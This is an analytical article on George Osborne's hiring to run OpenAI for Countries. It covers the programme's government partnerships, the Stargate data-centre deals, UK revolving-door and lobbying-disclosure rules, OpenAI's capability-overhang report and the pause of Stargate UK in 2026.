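# George Osborne's appointment to lead OpenAI for Countries

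## OpenAI for Countries before Osborne, May to December 2025

On 16 December 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that George Osborne would run OpenAI for Countries, its seven-month-old programme of partnerships with national governments. Osborne was the UK's chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister) from 2010 to 2016.

OpenAI for Countries offers governments a version of ChatGPT for their citizens, a start-up fund and help with data centres, and asks them to invest in OpenAI's American building project. By the time OpenAI hired Osborne, the programme's results included a very large construction project in Abu Dhabi, a non-binding agreement with the UK and several smaller deals.

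### Stargate, and why OpenAI needs governments

The American building project is called Stargate. Under the plan OpenAI published in January 2025, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, a new company would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, starting immediately with $100 billion. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). SoftBank took charge of the finances and OpenAI of operations.

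Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, as a site of nearly 1,000 acres with eight buildings under construction, each of 500,000 square feet, according to McKay in *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*. Projects of this size depend on the state, because public authorities grant the permits and regulate the electricity grid. On the day of the launch, Bisnow's *OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle Launch $500B JV For AI Infrastructure Investment* identified energy and grid capacity as the bottleneck for new data centres. Projects outside the United States also depend on Washington, because American export controls determine which countries can buy the most advanced chips.

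Governments are also customers. A ministry can bring in thousands of users with one contract, and a national school system far more. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests a less flattering motive, that officials who depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company when they make policy. This is conjecture, but it is fair to raise because OpenAI also wants permits, contracts and favourable rules from these governments.

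### The May 2025 offer

OpenAI launched the programme on 7 May 2025 as an initiative within Stargate. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) set out five parts.

The main part of the programme is building data centres in the partner country. The country gets computing capacity under its own laws, keeps sensitive data at home and may gain new local industry. It contributes a site, power and money. McKay reported that OpenAI and the partner governments would share the funding, on terms that vary by country.

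Citizens would get a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services. OpenAI would gain a national user base and the government's endorsement. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would decide how to adapt ChatGPT to each country's culture, a question that became important in the UAE.

OpenAI promised to keep developing its security controls as its models grow more powerful. Ten days later, it said in a note on its approach to security that it alone would approve each person and organisation given access to its models. It would also assess the risk of each new model before deployment, since some models might be unsuitable for some locations. A partner therefore accepts that OpenAI may withhold a model from a data centre the partner has helped to pay for.

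The start-up fund would combine local capital with OpenAI's. If the fund chose its investments well, the country would gain new companies and jobs, and some of those companies would presumably build on OpenAI's products.

Finally, the partner would invest in Stargate, so capital would also flow to the United States. The benefits OpenAI cited in return were "continued US-led AI leadership" and a growing network effect. It did not specify a shareholding, rate of return or reserved computing capacity, so this is the hardest part of the offer for the partner to value.

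OpenAI set a first target of ten projects with individual countries or regions, all "in coordination with the US government". Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s plan for “democratic AI”* (2025) describes Washington's role as approving another country's "sovereign" project. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* goes further, saying that every partnership requires American approval and matching funds. OpenAI's own terms, "coordination" and "commitments" to invest, are weaker than these critics' descriptions. The difference is small in practice where a project depends on chips that need an American export licence, and OpenAI wrote in its security note that it was already talking to the officials who oversee those controls.

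How much sovereignty a country gains this way depends on what it means by the word. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Malaysia, "We’ll provide the engine, and they’re going to be providing the steering." Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, reported that on the same panel Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, called the arrangement "probably as sovereign as it will get". The investor Nathan Benaich (2025), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, pointed out that the Emirati project relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. OpenAI can offer a country data held under its own law, but not AI that is sure to keep running through a dispute with Washington. That risk is real. Sherwood News reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered OpenAI's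 rival Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone.

### "Democratic AI" and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's case for the programme rests on a rivalry with China. Lehane was already making it in October 2024, when he told Albergotti, in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election and democratic AI*, that everything came down to whether democratic AI would prevail over autocratic AI. He compared the moment to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the post-war financial order. OpenAI made its fullest case in an interview with Brunswick Review (2025), arguing that only the United States and China can build AI at scale and that about $175 billion of infrastructure money around the world is waiting to be invested. On this view, whatever does not go to American-backed projects will go to Chinese-backed ones,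 so an American company that turns down a partner leaves that partner to China.

In May 2025, OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI that leaves people free to choose how they use and direct it, prevents governments from using it "to amass control", and develops in a free market. These conditions concern how people and governments use the technology, wherever it comes from.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company would work with G42, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank to build a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate in the United States and become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

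The choice is difficult to defend by OpenAI's own definition. The Preamble noted that the UAE already runs AI surveillance systems and tools to monitor critics, and that executives on the project spoke of Arabic data sets that leave out "culturally or religiously sensitive" material. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told the magazine that a company that serves a government without protections for free expression helps that government consolidate control. Researchers at Freedom House, which monitors political rights, wrote more generally in Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* that state investment in AI may enable censorship and surveillance, particularly in authoritarian countries. The critics objected that OpenAI had published no limits that would prevent misuse of its systems in the UAE, though none of this is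 evidence that anyone has misused them there.

OpenAI gave other reasons for the partnership: Emirati money would strengthen American infrastructure, an ally would get secure access to advanced AI, and the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. It had worked closely with the US government on the agreement and thanked President Trump for his support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already suggested in February 2024 that the UAE could lead international discussions on AI rules, when he was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a chip venture, according to Fortune (2024). MGX had been a founding shareholder of Stargate since January.

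The argument about China fits the Emirati case better than the argument about democracy does. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Emirati officials said they were "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep wider economic ties with both China and the United States. It also found that China was pressing hard to keep its influence. An American offer could plausibly draw the UAE closer to the United States, although some China hawks in Washington saw the project itself as a security risk. But this is an argument for alignment with the United States, not for democracy. McKay reported that OpenAI had told the White House science office that the "democratically aligned" countries were the entire world except China and a few allies, a description that includes the UAE.

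### An approach to Australia

Emails that the Australian government released under freedom of information law show how OpenAI took the offer to a new country. On the morning of 22 May 2025, the day of the Emirati announcement, Amelia Metcalf wrote to Peter Good, an official in the prime minister's department. Metcalf ran a government relations firm, Bourke Street Advisory, and had advised two former communications ministers. She asked for a meeting about OpenAI for Countries with Kwon, who would be in Canberra on 2 June. Good agreed that afternoon, and they set the meeting for 3 June because the 2nd was a public holiday.

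Metcalf's email, in the file from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025), repeats four of the five parts of the May offer almost word for word, including the investment in Stargate, but omits security. The meeting then grew as officials from foreign affairs, home affairs and industry heard of the visit and proposed a joint session, and the head of the department's national security division and a deputy secretary decided to attend. Kwon's party was also to spend two hours that day with Australia's Office of National Intelligence (ONI). He brought OpenAI's head of international business, its regional policy chief, a regional sales executive and Metcalf to the half-hour meeting at the prime minister's department.

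The officials' briefing note records how a government receiving OpenAI's offer understood it. The officials expected Kwon to describe Australia's proposed safety rules for high-risk AI as a possible barrier to investment. They thought OpenAI might ask Australia to co-invest in data centres in the United States, and might press it to "walk back" existing and proposed rules on copyright, privacy and accountability. They based this on OpenAI's published proposals in Washington, which by their summary included making users of AI liable instead of its developers. The note was a forecast, so it does not show what Kwon actually asked for. The officials also wrote that every UAE resident would get a free subscription to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, but OpenAI's announcement had promised only nationwide access.

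### The UK memorandum of July 2025

Ministers in the UK's technology department met OpenAI six times between January and June 2025, according to an answer to the House of Lords reproduced on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament (2025). On 21 July, Altman and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding setting out what the two sides intended to do together.

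The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) contains few firm commitments for either side. The two sides will look for ways to use advanced AI in government and business, possibly in justice, defence and education. OpenAI will help identify ways to meet the government's infrastructure goals, and may explore a role in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres. The company may also share more technical information with the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and leaves later purchasing decisions open. OpenAI (2025) called the terms "non-binding commitments to explore".

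Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail". Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reported that she wanted to know what public data OpenAI could use for training, and wanted an assurance that the data would stay in the UK under British law. She also recalled the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on the evidence of faulty software. In September, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, said in an answer carried in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) that the memorandum gives OpenAI no access to public data and does not commit the government to any spending.

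That reply did not answer the objection about detail. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Narayan pointed to the published texts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the department, responding to a freedom of information request, admitted the same month that it had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum. Ministers defend such agreements as a way to secure access to the best models, and the UK has similar ones with four other AI companies, so OpenAI's position is not exclusive. Another complaint was about Kyle's statement that government must treat big technology companies as it treats states. In a later Commons debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Technology Sovereignty*,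 an MP asked who the companies' citizens were in that case.

Ordinary government purchasing moved faster. After a pilot, the Ministry of Justice agreed in October 2025 to give 2,500 staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) presented the contract, along with an option for British customers to store their data in the UK, as progress that built on the memorandum.

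### Other partnerships by December 2025

OpenAI described very different arrangements as partnerships. Besides Abu Dhabi, it had announced data-centre projects in Narvik, in the far north of Norway, and in the UK, where Stargate UK was a venture with NVIDIA and the British company Nscale. Its plans to build in South Korea and Argentina were at the letter-of-intent stage.

The rest were memoranda or software deals. Estonia had arranged ChatGPT for its secondary schools before the programme existed, and Greece signed a memorandum on schools and start-ups in September. In Germany, OpenAI and the software company SAP planned a service for public employees from 2026. Australia joined in early December, six months after Kwon's visit, when OpenAI signed a memorandum with the data-centre company NextDC for a site in Sydney.

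### Osborne's career

Osborne came to this programme from politics and finance. He entered Parliament as a Conservative in 2001, ran the Treasury for six years under David Cameron, and lost the post in July 2016 when Theresa May became prime minister after the Brexit referendum. The next year he became editor of the *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper, and a paid adviser to BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. In 2021 he became a partner at Robey Warshaw, a small London bank that advises companies on mergers, and he stayed on when the American investment bank Evercore bought it in 2025. He also became chair of the British Museum in 2021 and an adviser to Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, in 2024.

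## The appointment and the revolving-door objection

OpenAI made Osborne a managing director and head of OpenAI for Countries, based in London, Ulea (2025) reported for Euronews the next day. LexisNexis' *OpenAI taps former UK finance minister Osborne to lead global Stargate expansion* gave his start date as January 2026.

Two senior colleagues described the job differently. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that Osborne would "expand existing partnerships and build new ones", and called the hire a "win-win-win" for governments, private partners and democratic AI, according to The Independent's *OpenAI hires former UK Chancellor George Osborne to put AI into government*. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, made the job sound more like consultancy. He said countries increasingly wanted to understand how AI fits into their economic strategy and into services such as health care and education,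 in a post on X quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hires Former UK Treasury Chief to Lead ‘OpenAI for Countries’ Initiative*. Osborne's job makes him both adviser and supplier, roles that a government would normally want different people to fill. Peers, in *OpenAI Lands Its British Politician*, a column for the technology publication The Information, called the title "a little vague" and asked why former British ministers appeal so much to American technology companies.

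Explaining his decision on X, Osborne wrote that he had asked himself which was "the most exciting and promising company in the world right now", and that his answer was OpenAI. He added that conversations with Altman, Lightcap and others had convinced him that they care about developing AI responsibly and spreading its benefits. He did not discuss what he would bring to OpenAI.

### His other posts

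Osborne's posts at Evercore, the British Museum and Coinbase could each create a conflict of interest if he held them alongside the OpenAI job. Evercore's clients could include firms that build or finance data centres. The museum's chair deals with the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which funds the museum. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) found that most ministerial meetings about AI were in four departments, including this one.

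The Coinbase role overlaps most directly with AI. At the Gitex technology fair in Dubai in December 2026, Osborne predicted that cryptocurrencies and blockchain would play an important part in payments made by AI agents, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات لاعب رئيسي في المشهد العالمي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). He may well believe this, but Coinbase stands to gain if governments act on that forecast, so officials who hear it from him need to know whether he still advises the company.

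No British public body is responsible for policing such overlaps. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers on new jobs until October 2025. When ACOBA (2017) considered Osborne's move to the *Evening Standard*, it wrote that it could not comment on conflicts between outside posts and that the employers must resolve them.

### Stokel-Walker's argument

Chris Stokel-Walker, a technology journalist, argued against the hire in the Guardian. He starts from the claim that AI companies now act like "quasi-governments". The comparison is partly right, because OpenAI signs agreements with ministers, offers a service to whole populations and helps plan infrastructure that draws as much power as a city. But it cannot tax or legislate, and it depends on governments for permits and export licences.

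Stokel-Walker argues that companies in this position hire politicians for their networks. If so, Osborne's value to OpenAI lies in access that he gained through public office and that smaller companies and the public lack. Stokel-Walker concludes that the terms of the partnerships should be public, and that the state should oversee AI infrastructure as it oversees utilities.

The claim about motive is the hardest part to prove, because OpenAI has a use for both a former chancellor's contacts and his knowledge of how a finance ministry reaches a decision. Neither remedy depends on settling the question of motive. If OpenAI can withhold a model from a data centre that a country helped to pay for, that country's citizens have reason to want to see the terms, whoever negotiated them.

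Publication alone would not achieve much. The British memorandum has been public since July 2025, and MPs still complain that they cannot tell what it commits anyone to. The missing information is in the commercial terms: who pays for a data centre, who gets its capacity, and what happens if OpenAI or the US government cuts off the service.

Utility-style oversight is the more demanding remedy, and OpenAI's own language partly supports it. Lehane said that Osborne's decision reflected "a shared belief that AI is becoming critical infrastructure", according to Capital Business' *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI* (2025). Governments commonly regulate electricity and water companies for continuity of supply, and often for price. A company that asks governments to treat its product as critical infrastructure has a weak case for refusing the oversight that usually comes with that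 status. Unlike a water company's customers, an AI supplier's customers can switch to a rival, but a government may find this difficult after building ChatGPT into its schools and ministries.

### The replies

Osborne had been out of office for more than nine years when he was appointed, which nearly settles the objection as far as confidential information is concerned. ACOBA used to count a gap of even seven or nine months in an applicant's favour, because inside knowledge loses value quickly. OpenAI was only seven months old when Osborne left the Treasury, so it is implausible that he made decisions there in the hope of this job. His party has also been in opposition since July 2024.

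Personal contacts stay useful for longer than confidential information does. Officials whom a chancellor knew in mid-career may run departments ten years later, and foreign counterparts rise too. Mark Carney, whom Osborne chose as governor of the Bank of England, became Canada's prime minister in 2025. The reply therefore addresses the misuse of information but only partly addresses access, which is Stokel-Walker's objection.

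Another defence is that governments gain from dealing with someone who understands how they work. British policy has long accepted a version of this, and ACOBA's letter on the *Evening Standard* recorded the government's view that it is in the public interest for experienced ministers to be able to move into business. Osborne can presumably tell OpenAI which promises a finance ministry will not believe, which could save both sides months. But he works for OpenAI, so a government gains only as far as its interests coincide with the company's. When a country decides whether to invest in Stargate, for example, his knowledge of how treasuries assess such requests helps the company making the request.

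Osborne gave his answer at Gitex, in a session on who holds power in the age of AI. Cabral (2026), in *Gitex 2026*, summarized it as governments, not Sam Altman, being in charge of AI ambitions. According to Al Bayan's fuller account, Osborne said that governments have the authority to make laws and rules for the industry and private companies do not. He stressed transparency, independent scrutiny and compliance with local and international law. He added that OpenAI and other leading developers are asking governments to regulate them, which he called unusual for technology companies.

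This is a good answer to the literal meaning of "quasi-governments", but it does less to address the underlying worry about who influences the governments that make the rules. A company can ask for regulation and still lobby hard over what it contains. The Australian officials who prepared for Kwon's visit in 2025 expected such lobbying on copyright, privacy and liability. If Osborne means transparency to cover OpenAI's dealings with states as well as its models, he has conceded Stokel-Walker's first demand.

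### The Business Appointment Rules and Osborne's record

Osborne's hire did not break the UK's rules on former ministers' jobs, because they no longer applied to him. The Business Appointment Rules require ministers to seek advice on new posts for two years after they leave office, and Osborne's two years ended in July 2018. ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025, two months before OpenAI announced the hire, and the government moved ACOBA's work on former ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, according to the official notice *ACOBA's closure* (2025). The closure did not affect Osborne, who would not have needed advice from either.

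The rules exist to counter two main suspicions: that a minister made decisions in the hope of a job, and that an employer could exploit official information the minister had seen. ACOBA's *Summary of business appointments applications* lists nine posts, paid and unpaid, that Osborne took up in his first years after leaving the Treasury. One was as chair of a group promoting the economy of northern England. He asked for advice on that post only after he had launched the group, and the committee replied that it could not advise in retrospect.

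The *Evening Standard* was the more serious case. Osborne applied to ACOBA on 13 March 2017, the newspaper announced his editorship on 17 March, and he signed the contract on 20 March. The committee did not finish its advice until 28 April. Osborne said that he had no part in timing the announcement, which his employer made because other media had found out. He offered no explanation for signing the contract, and the committee told him that doing so was "not in compliance" with the rules.

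ACOBA also looked for signs that the *Evening Standard* job was a reward. As chancellor, Osborne had used fines on banks for rigging the Libor interest rate to give £3 million and £1.5 million to two charity appeals that the newspaper supported. The committee accepted the Treasury's account that charities had applied in the normal way and that civil servants had assessed them. It let the appointment go ahead, but Osborne was not to use privileged information, contact the government about press regulation or lobby it for the newspaper until two years after he left office.

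Three months earlier, ACOBA (2017) had cleared the BlackRock job on similar terms. Osborne's contract there was to exclude work with the UK government, and the committee banned him from lobbying the government for BlackRock or its clients until July 2018. The ban on using privileged information had no end date but applied only to BlackRock. At OpenAI, he remains bound by the general law, including any duties under the Official Secrets Act.

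These letters show that ACOBA asked sensible questions but could not enforce the answers. City AM's *George Osborne’s successor Philip Hammond will have a say* noted in 2017 that the committee had no formal power to block the editorship. Outsiders could not easily check its work either. In April 2018 the information commissioner ruled that ACOBA could withhold its correspondence with Osborne about the job (ICO, *Office of the Advisory Committee on Businesses Appointments*, 2018). Eric Pickles, a Conservative former minister who later chaired the committee, told MPs in June 2025 that it was "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, *Revolving-doors shakeup*, 2025).

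The system that replaced it has one new penalty. McFadden (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the government would expect former ministers who seriously breach the rules to repay their severance payment. That payment is three months' ministerial salary, which is small compared with what a large technology company can offer.

### Rishi Sunak at Microsoft and Anthropic

The rules did apply to Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister until July 2024 and became a paid senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. ACOBA published its advice on the two jobs days before it closed.

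The committee was worried about Sunak's access to government, though it did not think that either job was a reward. He had led the government while it was setting AI policy, had set up what became the AI Security Institute, and was joining companies that wanted to influence future policy. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic concluded that it would be "impossible" to remove the appearance of lobbying if he initiated any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

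Sunak therefore accepted the same five conditions for each company. He may not use privileged information. For two years from leaving office he also could not:

- lobby the UK government for the company, or use his contacts there to its advantage;
- advise the company on bids for UK government work or on contracts with the government;
- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister;
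- initiate any contact with the government for the company.

He told the committee he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. As an MP, he was also subject to Parliament's ban on paid lobbying.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's Microsoft appointment noted that Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion invested, and that Sunak had met OpenAI one-to-one as prime minister. Government records list a meeting on 13 February 2023 about using AI in public services, which included a demonstration of a model.

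| Appointment | Time since leaving office | Limits on dealings with the UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Osborne, BlackRock, January 2017 | Almost 7 months | No lobbying until July 2018 |
| Osborne, *Evening Standard*, April 2017 | 9 months | No lobbying until July 2018; no contact on press regulation |
| Sunak, Microsoft and Anthropic, October 2025 | 14 months | No lobbying, contract advice or first contact until July 2026 |
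| Osborne, OpenAI, December 2025 | 9 years and 5 months | None |

Under Sunak's conditions, Osborne could not have done the British part of his job, which includes expanding a partnership with the UK government. But the difference between their cases is more than a technicality, because Sunak had run the government's AI policy the year before, whereas Osborne left office six years before ChatGPT existed. A two-year limit works reasonably well if the concern is recent inside information, but badly if it is access, because a minister's contacts do not expire on a fixed date. Even Sunak's restrictions on lobbying ended in July 2026.

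The rules also cover only part of Osborne's job, and changing the time limit would not fix that. ACOBA's lobbying bans applied only to dealings with the UK government, but most of OpenAI's partners are other states. Under those bans, a British minister could leave office and start negotiating with those states for OpenAI, provided he used no privileged information.

### What the public can find out

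Once a former minister is free to lobby, the public relies on disclosure for protection, and disclosure in the UK is patchy. The statutory register of lobbyists covers only people who lobby for paying clients, so in-house lobbyists do not have to register. Osborne falls outside it because he speaks for OpenAI as its employee. Transparency International UK calculated that at most 4 per cent of the organisations in the government's published meeting records appear on the register.

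The main alternative is the quarterly lists that departments publish of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, gave the figure of six meetings with OpenAI in early 2025 when she answered a House of Lords question about platform safety. According to Parallel Parliament's record, she mentioned support for businesses, public services and AI policy as subjects of the meetings, but did not say how many had dealt with safety.

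The technology department, DSIT (2026), listed one meeting between its ministers and OpenAI from October to December 2025. Kanishka Narayan met the company on 14 October to discuss AI regulation and infrastructure. The list has no entry for Osborne, who had not yet started work at OpenAI. Three entries give a date and a purpose but no organisation, including a discussion of "global trends and investment in the UK" on 11 December.

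According to DSIT, the first list of meetings to cover Osborne's time in the job, for January to March 2026, appeared on 3 July. The public could therefore wait six months to learn of a meeting in early January. Most entries name a company but not the people who attended, so an entry reading "OpenAI" would not show whether Osborne was there.

Much contact never appears in the lists. Transparency International UK noted that ministers need not report emails, WhatsApp messages or impromptu phone calls from lobbyists. In November 2026 the Guardian revealed that the American software company Palantir had lobbied a health minister over WhatsApp about using its software on patients' records. The exchange became public only because a campaign group had requested it under freedom of information law.

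Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, do not have to declare their contacts with lobbyists either. The Guardian reported in May 2026 that the prime minister's business aide had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies, which the aide had no duty to declare. Transparency International UK, which cites that report, does not name the companies, and no link has been established between the meetings and OpenAI or Osborne.

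## Osborne's first year in the job, 2026

During 2026 Osborne promoted OpenAI for Countries at events in Davos, Delhi, London and Toronto. The programme he took over focused mainly on data centres. In April OpenAI paused its British data-centre project. One of its newest agreements, with Chile, covers training and advice and commits neither side to spending.

### The Davos expansion

In January Osborne and Lehane pitched the programme to officials in Davos, Switzerland, where the World Economic Forum meets each year, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. On 21 January, in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) announced new initiatives in education, health, AI skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and support for start-ups. Parts of this were already in the May 2025 offer, but OpenAI now presented them as separate options,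 so a government could take a schools programme without hosting a data centre or investing in Stargate.

Education was the area furthest along. The first partners were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and CRUI, the association of Italian university rectors. They get wider access to OpenAI's tools, along with training and certificates for teachers and students, and they take part in research on how AI affects learning. Osborne wrote that OpenAI would also work with governments to improve its models and teaching tools.

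Most of the other initiatives were at an earlier stage. For example, OpenAI was exploring a flood and drought warning system with K-water, South Korea's national water authority. Osborne also said he hoped to work with partner countries' creative and cultural sectors, the field of his British Museum post.

OpenAI's report *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) listed eleven countries with partnerships: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. This nominally exceeded the target of ten projects that OpenAI had set in May 2025, but only six involved new data-centre capacity. Four other countries were education partners, which brought the number with some kind of arrangement to fifteen. Osborne had been in the job for a few weeks at most, so he inherited nearly all of these arrangements.

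### The capability overhang

OpenAI defined the capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. To measure it, the company counted reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem before answering. Harder questions typically take more of them, so OpenAI treated the count as a sign of how deeply people use the system and called it "thinking capabilities". The name is misleading because the count measures how much reasoning the model does, not what the user or the country is able to do.

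The comparison covers only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, because they all have the same access to reasoning models. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. The gap per message was almost threefold, so much of the difference came from heavy users sending more messages. OpenAI's employees averaged fifteen times the typical subscriber's use.

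OpenAI also compared the 70 or so countries with the most ChatGPT users. Subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. The gap was widest for demanding tasks. People in Singapore sent more than three times as many coding messages as the average user in a typical country. The leading countries were only 46 per cent ahead in looking up information or creating media.

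These figures show that some paying customers use ChatGPT far more intensively than others. The 95th percentile exceeds the median for any product that people use unevenly, so judging whether a factor of seven is large would require the same ratio for another tool, or for ChatGPT a year earlier. OpenAI gave neither. Its claim that the overhang is growing therefore rests on the models' progress rather than on these data.

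The ranking of countries is even weaker. OpenAI acknowledged that where $20 is a larger share of income, subscribers may be unusually heavy users, which could explain part of Pakistan's lead over richer countries. Osborne's phrase "per person" is also easy to misread. The figure is per active subscriber, so a country could top the ranking even if very few of its people used ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that its estimates are conservative because they leave out users of its most expensive plan and its developer tools. That is plausible for the gap between individuals, but it does not resolve the problems with comparing countries.

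Osborne's least supported claim was that the differences between countries "already translate into real productivity gains". The report's main evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The survey compared workers rather than countries, and workers' estimates of time saved don't measure output. Some people may also both use the features more and save more time because their work suits AI.

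The data also did little to support the report's purpose, which was to persuade governments to become partners. None of the three countries with the deepest use was on OpenAI's list of eleven partner countries, so their subscribers had reached that level without a partnership. A partnership might still help, particularly by reaching people who would never pay $20 a month, but OpenAI did not test this.

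### Delhi and London

In February Osborne made the argument in Delhi, telling countries "Don't be left behind." The warning has some force. If AI raises productivity as much as OpenAI expects, a country that waits several years may lose companies and skilled workers to countries that adopted it sooner. But this is an argument for adopting AI, and it favours OpenAI only if a partnership with the company is the best way to do so. A government could also follow the advice by buying from a rival or by dealing with several companies, as the UK does.

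On 4 June Osborne spoke at the SXSW London festival in a session on how governments turn AI policy into practice. SXSW London's *From Policy to Practice* (2026) listed "smart regulation" among the session's subjects. He said more about regulation in an interview there with the broadcaster CNBC.

Two days before the session, Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so the agencies could test the models' cyber capabilities. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Osborne told CNBC that OpenAI would comply. The concession was limited, because the order is voluntary and, as Quartz (2026) reported, explicitly rules out being interpreted as a licensing scheme.

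He advised governments in general to "create powerful regulatory bodies, but with a lot of flexibility" in how they operate. He also said OpenAI had suggested ways for governments to track safety and security issues "not just in the U.S., but more broadly", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models*.

There is a good case for flexibility, since detailed technical rules go out of date quickly in this field. But it also postpones many decisions until after a law has passed, when lobbying attracts less attention. A regulator's power depends partly on whether it can stop a company from releasing a model, and Trump's order gives no agency that authority.

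OpenAI's position changed during the year. On the day Trump signed the order, the company published a blueprint for federal regulation. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists in the Commerce Department to oversee the safety of advanced models, whereas the White House had chosen the National Security Agency. By September OpenAI was calling for binding national safety rules. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described this as a reversal.

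### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with NVIDIA and Nscale, in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It planned to run its models on computers in the UK for public services, banks and national security work that need to keep data in the country. The sites included Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in one of the government's AI Growth Zones.

OpenAI committed to less than the publicity for Stargate UK suggested. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*, the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 NVIDIA chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. This meant OpenAI had promised only to consider buying the output of a facility that Nscale would provide. OpenAI never disclosed a total investment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

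On 9 April 2026, nine days after that quarter ended, OpenAI paused the project. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported that Cobalt Park had about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity, with no construction under way and no planning applications for more.

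OpenAI's complaint about energy is well founded. Industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States or Norway, The Next Web reported. Requests to connect to the grid tripled between November 2024 and June 2025, from 41 to 125 gigawatts. A connection takes three to eight years, while a data centre can be built in about two years at most. But British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so its price alone does not explain why the company stopped it seven months later.

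The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. The government had wanted to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and in late March ministers adopted an interim position without the exemption. The timing fits OpenAI's explanation, but rules on training matter most where a company trains its models, and Stargate UK was meant to run them. The Next Web suggested that operating in Britain might still expose OpenAI to legal claims there. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable" when the rest of Europe had similar copyright issues.

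Money probably mattered too, because OpenAI was preparing to go public. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, thought OpenAI had paused the project out of prudence before the listing, and perhaps to press ministers for clearer support. OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reported that the company did not plan to expand its main Texas data centre and had closed its AI video app. But construction continued in the United States, so British conditions may have determined which project OpenAI gave up first.

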